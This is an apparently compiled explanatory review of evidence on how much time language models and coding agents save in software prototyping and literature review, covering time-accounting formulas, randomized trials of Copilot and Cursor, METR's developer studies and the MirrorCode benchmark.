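# Do language models speed up software prototyping and literature review? Time saved, checking costs and how to measure them

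## What does it mean for a language model to filter or speed up research work?

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and writes new text, including code, by predicting what comes next. Researchers and software developers use language models to choose what to read or try, and to code and read faster. Whether this saves time depends on how long people still spend instructing the model, waiting for its output, checking it and fixing errors.

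Coding tools differ in how much they do between human decisions. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a developer types in a code editor, and the developer accepts or ignores them. A coding agent takes a task in ordinary words, edits files, runs the code and tries again after errors, often for many steps before a person looks. Some agents run inside the editor and others from the command line, a text window for typing instructions to the computer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of command-line agents, notes that earlier research on usage records has mostly covered editor tools.

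Literature tools combine a language model with a database of papers. According to the OECD, many researchers search by hand, typing a query into Google Scholar, skimming the first few papers and following the citations until they have too many papers to manage. The OECD says that one tool, Elicit, splits this work into subtasks such as searching, summarising and classifying, and does them faster and more systematically.

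### Filters and accelerators

A language model acts as an accelerator when it speeds up a step that a person would have taken anyway, such as writing a function or summarising a paper. It acts as a filter when it selects what people should look at or try, such as which of two thousand abstracts to read or which of thirty ideas to test.

A filter can err by keeping rubbish or by discarding something valuable. Readers lose time on rubbish but usually notice it soon, whereas they see no sign of a paper that was discarded. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, call this the bias of ignorance: "you don't know what you don't get".

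Suppose a search returns 2,000 abstracts, of which 50 are relevant, and a model keeps 300, including 48 of the relevant ones. The reader skips 1,700 abstracts, and the filter's recall (the share of relevant studies it keeps) is 96%. But in real use, nobody knows how many abstracts are relevant, and a spot check of 100 discards would find at least one of the two lost papers only about one time in nine. Measuring what a filter loses can therefore require much of the reading it was supposed to save.

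Ideas are harder to filter than papers because often nobody can tell which ones are good until someone tests them. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024) treats the problem as a search in which a predictive model ranks the candidates so that scientists can test the most promising first. Better predictions can shorten the search and make success more likely, though a laboratory that cannot run enough tests may benefit little. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue that the search needs human judgment at two points. People must choose which part of an enormous space of combinations to explore and decide whether a candidate is good enough to go forward.

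A useful filter must also be able to reject items, because a ranking in which everything looks promising saves no time. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) argues that human scientists still have to reject what does not hold up.

Filtering research work and speeding it up reinforce each other. Raffel observes in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* that coding agents cut the effort a research project takes and help researchers explore more ideas in parallel. When a rough version of an idea takes an afternoon to build, researchers can build it to decide whether the idea is worth a month of work.

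### The steps of the work

A prototype is a first working version of a program, which a developer builds to test an idea and does not yet have to maintain. A developer or researcher can use a language model in nearly every step of building a prototype or reviewing literature.

| Work | Step | What it consists of | What a language model can take on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Specify | Deciding what the program must do and how its parts fit | Drafting a plan for a person to accept or change |
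| Prototype | Write | Turning the plan into code | Suggesting lines (autocomplete) or writing whole files and tests (agents) |
| Prototype | Run | Starting the program and watching what happens | Running it and collecting the errors (agents only) |
| Prototype | Debug | Tracing a failure to its cause and fixing it | Proposing and trying fixes |
| Review | Search | Turning a question into queries and following citations | Proposing queries and running them |
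| Review | Screen | Deciding which studies belong in the review | Sorting titles, abstracts or full texts |
| Review | Extract | Taking methods and numbers out of each study | Filling in a table of results |
| Review | Synthesise | Weighing the studies together and writing the account | Drafting text |
| Review | Check | Comparing claims and citations with the sources | Flagging mismatches for a person to settle |

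Screening is the clearest example of filtering, although the search before it also leaves things out. Most of the other entries are ways to speed up work. People delegate each step to different degrees. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) describes a project in which the team delegated most of the coding, testing and debugging but kept most decisions about the program's architecture.

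The classic list of review steps in Lahlou and colleagues' paper is slightly different. It begins with formulating the problem, includes assessing each study's quality, and has no separate step for checking the finished text. Omitting that step makes sense when the person writing the synthesis has read the papers, but checking becomes a separate task when a model drafts the synthesis.

### Counting the time

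A fair count includes all the human time that a task takes with AI:

*expected time with AI = instructing + waiting + checking + (chance of failure × repair time)*

The net time saving is the time the task takes by hand minus this sum. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says that estimating a speedup from a model's abilities would require recording much the same things, namely the time spent prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand.

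A hypothetical task takes 240 minutes without AI. With AI, the person spends 20 minutes instructing, 10 waiting and 60 checking, and there is a 30% chance of a 180-minute repair. The expected time is 20 + 10 + 60 + (0.3 × 180) = 144 minutes, a saving of 40%. If checking instead takes 120 minutes and the chance of repair is 50%, the expected time is 20 + 10 + 120 + (0.5 × 180) = 240 minutes, so AI saves no time. Of the 96 additional minutes, 60 come from longer checking and 36 from the higher chance of repair.

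The 144 minutes are an average. In the first case, seven tasks in ten take 90 minutes each, and the other three take 270 minutes each, longer than the work would have taken by hand. Someone who tries the tool only once or twice can easily overestimate or underestimate the time it saves.

Even if the model never failed, the person in the first case would still spend 90 minutes instructing, waiting and checking, so they could never work more than about 2.7 times faster (240 ÷ 90). *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives this limit as a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job a tool cannot speed up limits the speedup of the whole job. Likewise, in a project, a slow stage elsewhere can cancel out the time saved on one task.

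Each term of the formula can be counted in more than one way. Waiting counts in full only if the person does nothing else meanwhile, and some developers told METR (2026) that their time was hard to report because they worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran. Repair can mean making a small fix or starting again. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, uses a formula of the same shape but assumes that a person redoes every failed task from scratch. On that assumption, the first case above would take 162 minutes.

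A person can also discard the output and ask again. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, assumes that workers prompt and check until an attempt succeeds, so the expected time is the time for one attempt divided by its chance of success. In the first case, this is 90 ÷ 0.7, or about 129 minutes, slightly less than repairing takes. In the second, it is 150 ÷ 0.5, or 300 minutes, much longer than repairing takes. The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is doubtful when the model hasn't been given information it needs.

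The theory also covers runs of several steps in which a person checks only the final result, which is how people often use coding agents. One check takes less work than three. But if writing, running and debugging each went right 90% of the time, independently, the whole run would go right only 73% of the time. Agents can do better than this because running the code exposes some errors in time to fix them. Still, fewer failures may not mean proportionally less repair work. METR expects that an AI system needing half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complex ways, with each failure taking more labour to fix.

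### Errors that nobody catches

The formula counts repair time only when someone finds the error. Lijo imagines two analysts who each use AI to write a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the original company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six, with the two wrong figures still in the brief. The second analyst appears to save more time, but the errors will cause problems for somebody later.

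To compare such cases, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors per task that reach the final user. The result is the longest an error can take to fix before the tool stops saving time overall. In the worked example, AI saves 96 minutes per task. If it also let through five more errors per hundred tasks than work by hand, it would still save time as long as each error took less than 96 ÷ 0.05 = 1,920 minutes, or 32 hours, to fix. That limit is generous for a throwaway prototype, but perhaps not for a review that guides medical treatment.

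In Lijo's model of how long to check a draft, the chance of still having missed an error shrinks exponentially with checking time. Let *k* be the average time it takes to find an error when there is one, *R* the time to repair it and *c* the loss from letting it through, all in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only when the share of faulty drafts exceeds *k* ÷ (*c* − *R*). If *k* is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. Above the threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of that share. In this example, it is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are faulty and under one minute when 1% are.

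A person who knows the share of faulty drafts and checks for the best length of time will save time with a better model but hand over faulty work just as often, as long as that share stays above the threshold. In this example, the work handed over is faulty in about 0.85% of all tasks, the same figure as the threshold. This exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search, and Lijo finds that it fails under other shapes. A more robust prediction is that people who trust a model too much will check less, finish sooner and let more errors through.

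### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomized controlled trial assigns people or tasks to AI or no AI by chance, so a difference in average time is due to the tool rather than to who chose it. Each task is normally done only once, so a trial can't show how long a particular task would have taken under the other condition. Trials also miss people who refuse to take part and tasks that participants withhold. METR reports that some developers no longer want to work without AI, and that others hold back the tasks they would most hate to do by hand. Company records cover real work by thousands of people, but early adopters may differ from other workers. Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in groups that adopted a tool with changes in groups that had not yet adopted it. This removes only the differences between groups that stay constant. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that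 company statements about how much code AI writes measure adoption rather than the effect of AI.

Surveys are cheap and broad, and they can cover things that no log contains, such as what a person would have done without AI. Their main weakness, according to METR (2026), is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. According to *Evolving with AI* (2026), surveys show what developers recognise, whereas usage logs show what they do.

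Transcripts, the saved exchanges between a person and a model, fall between the two. METR (2026) had a language model read transcripts and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR then divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, measured by counting every ten-minute window with at least one typed message. The method leaves out work done without AI and includes jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, so METR treats the result as a soft upper bound on the true gain. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a similar warning about estimates from code records. The choice of tasks matters for every kind of evidence, so METR (2026) distinguishes uplift (the factor by which AI changes productivity) on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value.

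## How much faster can a first working prototype be built?

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports what its team from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT believed was the first controlled trial of an AI coding tool with professional programmers. In May and June 2022, shortly before the public release of GitHub's autocomplete tool Copilot, the team asked 95 freelancers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the other group's 161 minutes.

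This measures uplift on old tasks, and it means the programmers with Copilot worked about 2.3 times as fast. The trial was small, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 21% to an 89% reduction in time, or from about 1.3 to 9 times as fast. The comparison includes only the 35 people in each group who completed both the task and the closing survey, which leaves out ten people with Copilot and fifteen without. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, the averages understate its effect. All four people who needed more than 300 minutes worked without Copilot, but the result holds when Peng and colleagues exclude them.

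### Why a small web server suits AI

The programmers received a skeleton of the project and twelve tests, which they could read but not change. Timing started when a programmer took a personal copy of the project and ended with their first submission that passed all twelve tests. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150 minutes.

In this set-up, nearly every human step in the formula for expected time is short. Instructing was quick because the whole specification fit into about twenty lines of comments. The server only had to turn a text request into a text response, without handling network traffic. There was no older code to read first, and web servers are a common exercise with many published examples. The tests did the checking, which took no human time. Errors that the tests missed added no time either, since Peng and colleagues did not examine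 the quality of the code.

A researcher's prototype shares some of these advantages, since it is often small and often starts from an empty folder. But the researcher usually has no finished specification and no tests, and has to work out what the program should do while building it.

Later trials mostly found smaller gains. According to *Vibe Coding*, the consulting firm McKinsey measured savings similar to GitHub's among more than forty of its own developers, but every study of a broader population found smaller savings than GitHub did. The size of the gain seems to depend on the task. An experiment at ANZ Bank with about 100 participants found a 42% gain in speed on short algorithmic exercises in Python. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomized trial with 96 Google developers, used a more realistic task in C++ and found that developers with AI were about 21% faster.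 These studies also differed in their tools and participants, so the task may explain only part of the gap.

The trials had different results on who gains most. In the web-server trial, less experienced programmers tended to save more time, though the pattern fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At Google, senior developers gained more than junior ones. Beginners may gain because they get code they could not have written, and experts may gain because they spot bad suggestions sooner, so which group gains more could well depend on the task.

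### Building on unfamiliar code

Many prototypes extend existing software, such as another laboratory's analysis program. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied this case in two stages between October 2024 and January 2025. In the first stage, programmers added a feature to a Java web application they had never seen. In the second, other programmers extended the resulting code without AI. Of the 151 people who finished a task in either stage, 95% were professional developers.

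In the first stage, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI. For people who described themselves as habitual users of AI assistants, Borg and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 56%, close to the web-server result. However, they let participants choose whether to use AI instead of assigning them at random, because people told to give up their usual tools might have used them anyway. The people who chose AI included more Java beginners, which could make the tool look worse. The statistical model adjusts for Java skill and habitual AI use, but it can't adjust for any differences the questionnaires didn't capture, such as motivation.

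The times are rough. About half of the participants took breaks, so the researchers asked them to estimate their working time to the nearest half hour and used those estimates instead of the recorded times. They also discarded 11 working times of more than 16 hours. In both groups, about a third of the people assigned to the first stage handed in working code, and over half of the rest never started.

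A trial that leaves out preparation time will also miss any help AI gives with learning tools or setting them up. One participant in the second stage, working without AI, spent 12 to 16 hours studying tools that had changed since they last used Java. Borg and colleagues excluded those hours and counted 13 hours of work. Another participant spent about six hours setting up the computing environment. For someone new to a language or framework, preparation can take as long as writing the program.

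Adding a feature to someone else's program also differs from changing one's own, because developers who know their code well may benefit less from a tool that finds the relevant parts for them.

### What people learn while the model works

A developer who finishes sooner may also understand less of what they have built. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds broad agreement among randomized studies that AI raises people's performance while they use it. There is much less evidence on learning. Experiments that measure it have at most about a thousand participants, and the usage records with millions of entries do not measure it.

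*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives an example from outside programming, in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, and then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items correctly per minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had not. Their speed with AI also overstated how well they later did without it. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more often. Solving logic puzzles is also very different from working with a code library, where a programmer can look things up.

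Not fully understanding a prototype's code matters little if its author only shows it to a colleague and then deletes it. But if they later have to explain why it produced a surprising result, they will have to learn what they skipped, and those hours should count as time spent checking.

### What agents can build alone

The trials above mostly tested tools that suggest code to a person. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, tests how large a program an agent can write without human help. The agent can run an existing program and read its documentation and some example inputs, but it can't see the code. It must write a new program that produces exactly the same output, without internet access. The 25 target programs include tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and data compression. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that agents can't pass by storing the right answers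 in a table. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than forty commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect even though it doesn't meet the strict standard.

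Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks for the same job. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times the agent's 14 hours. The wide range reflects how uncertain the human estimate is. The ratio also compares a person's working time with the agent's running time, during which a person could do something else. The human hours would go into instructing the agent and checking its work, which the benchmark's makers had done in advance by choosing a documented program and assembling its tests. The agent saves weeks of work only if someone would otherwise have built the program without it.

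Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in June 2026, solving 56% of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Only perfect results count as solved. A prototype can have small faults, so a near miss like gotree would often be good enough to test an idea, and the share of usable prototypes may be higher than 56%.

MirrorCode is too easy a stand-in for prototyping in one important way. The original program fully specifies what the new one should do, whereas people build a prototype partly because nobody yet knows what it should do. A researcher who asks for "a tool to compare these trees" may discover only after seeing the first version that they wanted a different comparison, which no agent could have determined by running tests.

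Memory may also help the agents, because the target programs are open source and the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on others that had them, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the results. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter objected instead that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so an agent can build them piece by piece. If so, the number of lines of code is a poor guide to which prototypes an agent can handle, because success with gotree would not carry over to a program of the same length whose parts depend heavily on one another.

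In other ways the benchmark is harder than ordinary prototyping. The agents can't download ready-made packages, which most programmers would do in the first few minutes, and nobody answers their questions or points out their mistakes. One of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600 with no human involvement. A person who checked its progress after a day might have saved much of that time and money.

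### Accounts from people who tried it

Individual accounts show how people divide the work with a model, which averages do not. One participant in the Java trial of late 2024, identified by a code name, had 30 years of development experience but had not written Java for 15 years and had never used Spring Boot, the framework behind the application. Using the AI code editor Cursor, they finished in 4.5 hours and hardly touched the code by hand. They compared the AI to an experienced but lazy colleague who "sometimes gives hacky answers" and said they had to keep reminding it to follow current practice. They were sure the job would have taken much longer without AI, but they did it only once, so the time saved is unknown. The account also doesn't show what poor code a less experienced programmer would have accepted.

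Another participant acted as a mentor to Cline, an early coding agent that did most of the work, and finished in five hours. The code received the highest quality score in the first stage, and its tests exercised 98% of its lines. But it added 3,094 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. The account does not show whether the feature needed that much code or how long the next person would take to read it.

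Complaints were also common. Borg and colleagues counted ten written comments about AI failing, giving wrong suggestions or getting in the way, and five about gains in speed. People write about what annoys them, so these counts are weak evidence of how often AI helped.

More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Not all the tasks were prototypes, and the result doesn't show how much time the models saved, because work that falls short may need ten minutes of repair or a fresh start. In MirrorCode, however, Epoch AI found that agents could reproduce large programs when the target was exact, so much of the remaining human work may lie in defining the target exactly.

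### How much checking a prototype needs

A prototype usually needs less checking than production code (the code that a company's customers rely on) because few people use it, it rarely holds private data, and its author is often watching when it fails. If a button does nothing, the author notices and asks the agent to fix it.

Lijo's model gives rough estimates of this, on the premise that checking is worthwhile only above a certain share of faulty drafts. The table assumes that one draft in ten is faulty and that a repair takes 10 minutes. The other inputs are invented for illustration.

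| Use of the program | Loss from an error | Average time to find it | Checking pays above | Best checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, then deleted | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 25% faulty | None |
| Tool for the author's own work | 10 hours | 5 minutes | 0.85% faulty | 12 minutes |
| Result for a paper, visible error | 80 hours | 5 minutes | 0.10% faulty | 23 minutes |
| Result for a paper, hidden error | 80 hours | 1 hour | 1.25% faulty | 2 hours 5 minutes |

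The program could be identical in all four rows. The best checking time rises from zero to 23 minutes when the program is used for a published result instead of a demonstration, and then to about two hours when the error is hard to find. If the model saved only an hour or two of writing, checking in the last case would use up all the time saved.

Research code often belongs in that last row. An analysis that drops a tenth of the data or tests a method on its own training examples still produces a plausible number, so the error is harder to notice than a crash. Reading the code may not reveal such an error, and the researcher may have to recompute the result another way or run the program on made-up data with a known answer. Both checks take time that a software demonstration would not need, and a researcher who did not write the code has less idea where to look.

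A bug in a quick prototype can also mislead a researcher who is deciding whether an idea deserves a month of work. If the bug makes the idea look good, the month of work will probably expose the error, but much of that time will have been wasted. If it makes the idea look bad, the researcher drops the idea and never learns of the mistake, just as a researcher never learns of a relevant paper that a filter discarded. It therefore makes sense to check a disappointing prototype at least as carefully as a promising one, although it is tempting to move on to the next idea instead.

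Checking habits in ordinary software work are only partly reassuring. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026, and 89.8% said they regularly verify AI-generated code. Reading the code by hand was more common than running automated tests. Reading by hand suits a short script, but it takes longer as agents write more code, and it is the method most likely to miss a plausible wrong number.

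### From prototype to maintained software

Prototypes often stay in use, and someone then has to fix, extend and explain them, often not the original author. Developers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. If AI-written prototypes contain more technical debt, the extra maintenance will cancel out part of the time saved at the start.

In the second stage of the Java trial, Borg and colleagues randomly assigned new programmers to extend, by hand, code that had been written with or without AI. The 40 people who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the 35 who received code written without AI took 173. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code.

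Borg and colleagues found no clear difference in this stage, but that doesn't show there is none. They had planned for at least 128 people and got 75, enough to detect a large effect reliably but not a moderate one. The data are compatible with AI use adding 38 minutes to each later change. Over ten such changes, that would come to more than six hours, probably more than AI saved in writing the feature. The data are also compatible with AI use saving more than 38 minutes per change.

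Code quality did not differ significantly either. The researchers measured it partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. The score is an average across files and does not penalize the total amount of code. The two people who added the most code with AI also scored highest. One of them added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a bundled styling library. Each part may be easy to read, but a maintainer still has more code to look after.

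All the code in the second stage had already passed acceptance tests and belonged to a small, orderly application. A typical prototype may have no tests, no handling of unexpected inputs and no plan for many users at once, and the trial did not measure the work of adding them. Evidence from whole projects is more concerning. Borg and colleagues cite a difference-in-differences study of 806 GitHub projects, in which teams that adopted Cursor wrote code much faster but ended up with more complex code and more warnings from automatic checks.

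Developers have similar concerns. In the survey by Jahan and colleagues, 68.6% agreed that AI-generated solutions may harm a system's long-term architecture, and 73.0% that AI-assisted development may harm collaboration, learning or skills. In their comments and in 20 follow-up interviews, participants attributed rework to vague requirements, missing knowledge of the project and unrequested changes by the AI. They also described cases where AI improved old code and its tests. The survey collected opinions from volunteers in one country and did not measure hours, so it helps to show where problems arise but not how large they are.

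Developers can limit the cost by throwing the prototype away once they have learned what they needed from it, then building the real program from a clean plan. This advice is old, but developers often ignored it because it meant building the same program twice. Agents greatly reduce the work of the second build. A finished prototype also gives them much of what the agents in MirrorCode had, which was a running program whose behaviour they could copy. The developer would still have to decide which behaviours were intended and write tests for them, because an agent told to match the prototype exactly will also reproduce its bugs.

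## Do experienced developers work faster on code they already know?

METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI saves time for developers who have worked on a program for years and already know where a change belongs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI. This was the first independent randomized trial among the studies reviewed in *Vibe Coding*, and it measured AI's effect on productivity in old tasks.

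### How the first trial worked

The developers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split longer jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. After they made these forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each job, so they could not save the easy jobs for one condition. METR paid them $150 an hour.

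They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and did most of the work in February and March 2025. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. A task normally ended with a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that another developer reviews before it is added to the main code. The developers reported their own working time, including time spent on any changes the reviewer asked for.

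The 19% increase in completion time has a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. It corresponds to an uplift factor of about 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19) on old tasks. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown of 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

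*log(actual time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error*

*AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The logarithm turns proportional differences into additive ones, so *b* reflects the proportional effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast, and e^*b* − 1 gives the 19%.

The interval is calculated as if the 246 tasks were independent, although they come from only 16 people. Two methods that allow for this gave similar intervals, and a third gave a somewhat wider one. Because the interval's lower end is a slowdown of only 2%, the trial is fairly weak evidence that AI slowed these developers at all, but much stronger evidence that AI did not save them the quarter of their time they expected.

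### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Their measured time was 19% longer with AI than without it.

Outside experts' predictions were no more accurate. Becker and colleagues described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% cut in time and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

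The developers overestimated how much time AI would save on nearly all the tasks, but they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest and where AI would help more. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank.

The developers may have kept believing that AI made them faster, even after months of experience, because nobody did the same task twice and so they had no direct comparison. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have mistaken ease for speed, or valued ease enough to accept slower work.

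Other developers reported similar gains at the time. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey, opened in May 2025, in which 44 of 57 employees of a technology company reported productivity gains of at least 25%. They did different work from METR's participants and may have been right. But METR's participants also reported large gains even though they worked more slowly, so the survey can't show whether these employees worked faster. In a later survey by METR, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about this gap between reported and measured speed.

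### Why AI did not save time

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten. Many of these checks split an already small sample, so they suggest causes without proving them.

One likely cause is unreliable output. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI in Cursor generated, and they often read, tested or edited the rest before rejecting it. One spent at least an hour on an AI solution, then undid it all and wrote the code by hand. Accepted code needed work too. All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

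Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings of the work. With AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes 119 minutes with AI, that is about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting. These 16 minutes don't account for all of the 19 extra minutes, even if AI saved no time on writing code. Developers also spent time writing instructions and were idle somewhat more often. Some of the extra time may also be counted under ordinary activities, such as debugging code that they later discarded.

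AI slowed the developers down more on kinds of task they had done before and on tasks they could do from memory, because their own knowledge left less for AI to add. It could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Much of what the developers knew about their projects was also not written down. One said that a line had to stay to keep the code compatible with older versions in an unusual case, and that such things are very hard to convey to a model.

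The rules allowed the developers to stop using AI when it slowed them down, and none of this explains why they didn't. Becker and colleagues think the developers overused AI because they were optimistic about it.

One participant's experience shows how the time was lost. They were the only active maintainer of a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and they completed 19 tasks in about 31 hours, mostly using Cursor's agent when AI was allowed. When they asked for large numbers of tests, the agent's code did not follow conventions visible in neighbouring folders and contained outdated versions of web standards. After the maintainer extensively reworded the instructions, the agent produced three or four good tests in a row, then went wrong again, and the maintainer had to restart it. They found repetitive work more engaging with the agent but did not think it was faster.

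One of this maintainer's test-writing tasks with AI took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the estimated hour. A single overrun is poor evidence that AI slowed the work, because the maintainer also overestimated some tasks and underestimated others without AI. Only the average over many tasks can separate the effect of AI from errors in the estimates.

### Could the trial itself have caused the slowdown?

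Most of the checks on the trial's methods support the result. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the times developers reported. It was also 24% among developers who used similar editors in both conditions, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain it. Becker and colleagues checked 54 recordings of tasks meant to be done without AI and found AI use in only 3.

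A more serious objection is that developers may have done more work on a task when AI was available. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, though this difference could be due to chance, and longer code is not necessarily more useful. If the extra code was valuable, the 19% slowdown overstates the loss in productivity. However, developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

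The developers may also have had too little practice, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Their results did not clearly improve over the first 50 hours of use. Only two developers are known to have had more than 50 hours, too few to show whether longer practice helps. The first was faster with AI, which initially suggested that skill takes longer to develop. The second, who reported after publication that they had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, was slower with AI. Adding their tasks reduced the experienced group's speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

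### The follow-up and its missing data

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It covered 57 developers, 143 repositories (collections of a project's code) and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 worked on more varied projects, some of them smaller and less mature.

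With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures correspond to an uplift on old tasks of about 1.22 and 1.04, respectively. Both intervals include no effect. For the returning developers, the change from the earlier 19% slowdown looks large, but the intervals for the earlier and later results overlap slightly, and six of the original developers are missing from the later one.

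METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. One participant had already said after the first trial that they were unlikely to join another for this reason. If the developers who stayed out were those who gained most from AI, the data understate how useful it was.

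Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

Withholding a single task of this kind can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. A regression like METR's averages proportional changes instead of adding up hours, so it would show a saving of about 21%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, both methods show no saving.

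METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Lower pay gave developers less reason to accept working without AI, so it probably worsened both problems and lowered the measured speedup further. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare. METR thinks people and tasks were missing mainly because developers expected more from AI than before.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that proved hardest without AI, the finished tasks make working without AI look faster than it is, which again understates the benefit of AI. Adjusting for the forecasts removes only part of this bias, because a developer may discover how hard a task is only after starting it.

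Running agents in parallel can bias the result in either direction. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes while its user does something unrelated. If the user reports all 40 minutes, AI looks slower than it is, because the user also got other work done in that time. If they report none, AI may look faster than it is, because they may leave out the time spent returning to the task and remembering where they were. METR considers the reported times unreliable for developers who worked this way, but considers this problem less severe than the missing people and tasks.

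Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests, also depended on whether they could use AI. This biases the comparison of times in a direction that depends on which version was better. If people wrote more tests because AI made them easier to write, the comparison misses that benefit.

Because the main problems make AI look less useful, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. This depends on whether the withheld tasks are the ones where AI helps most. The first trial gives some support for that, since developers overestimated AI's usefulness but ranked tasks by it fairly well. METR also believes, partly from talking to participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

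### Which tasks and developers gained most

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's published data to see how much AI's effect on speed varied. TFD estimated a 6% speedup for the whole sample. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%.

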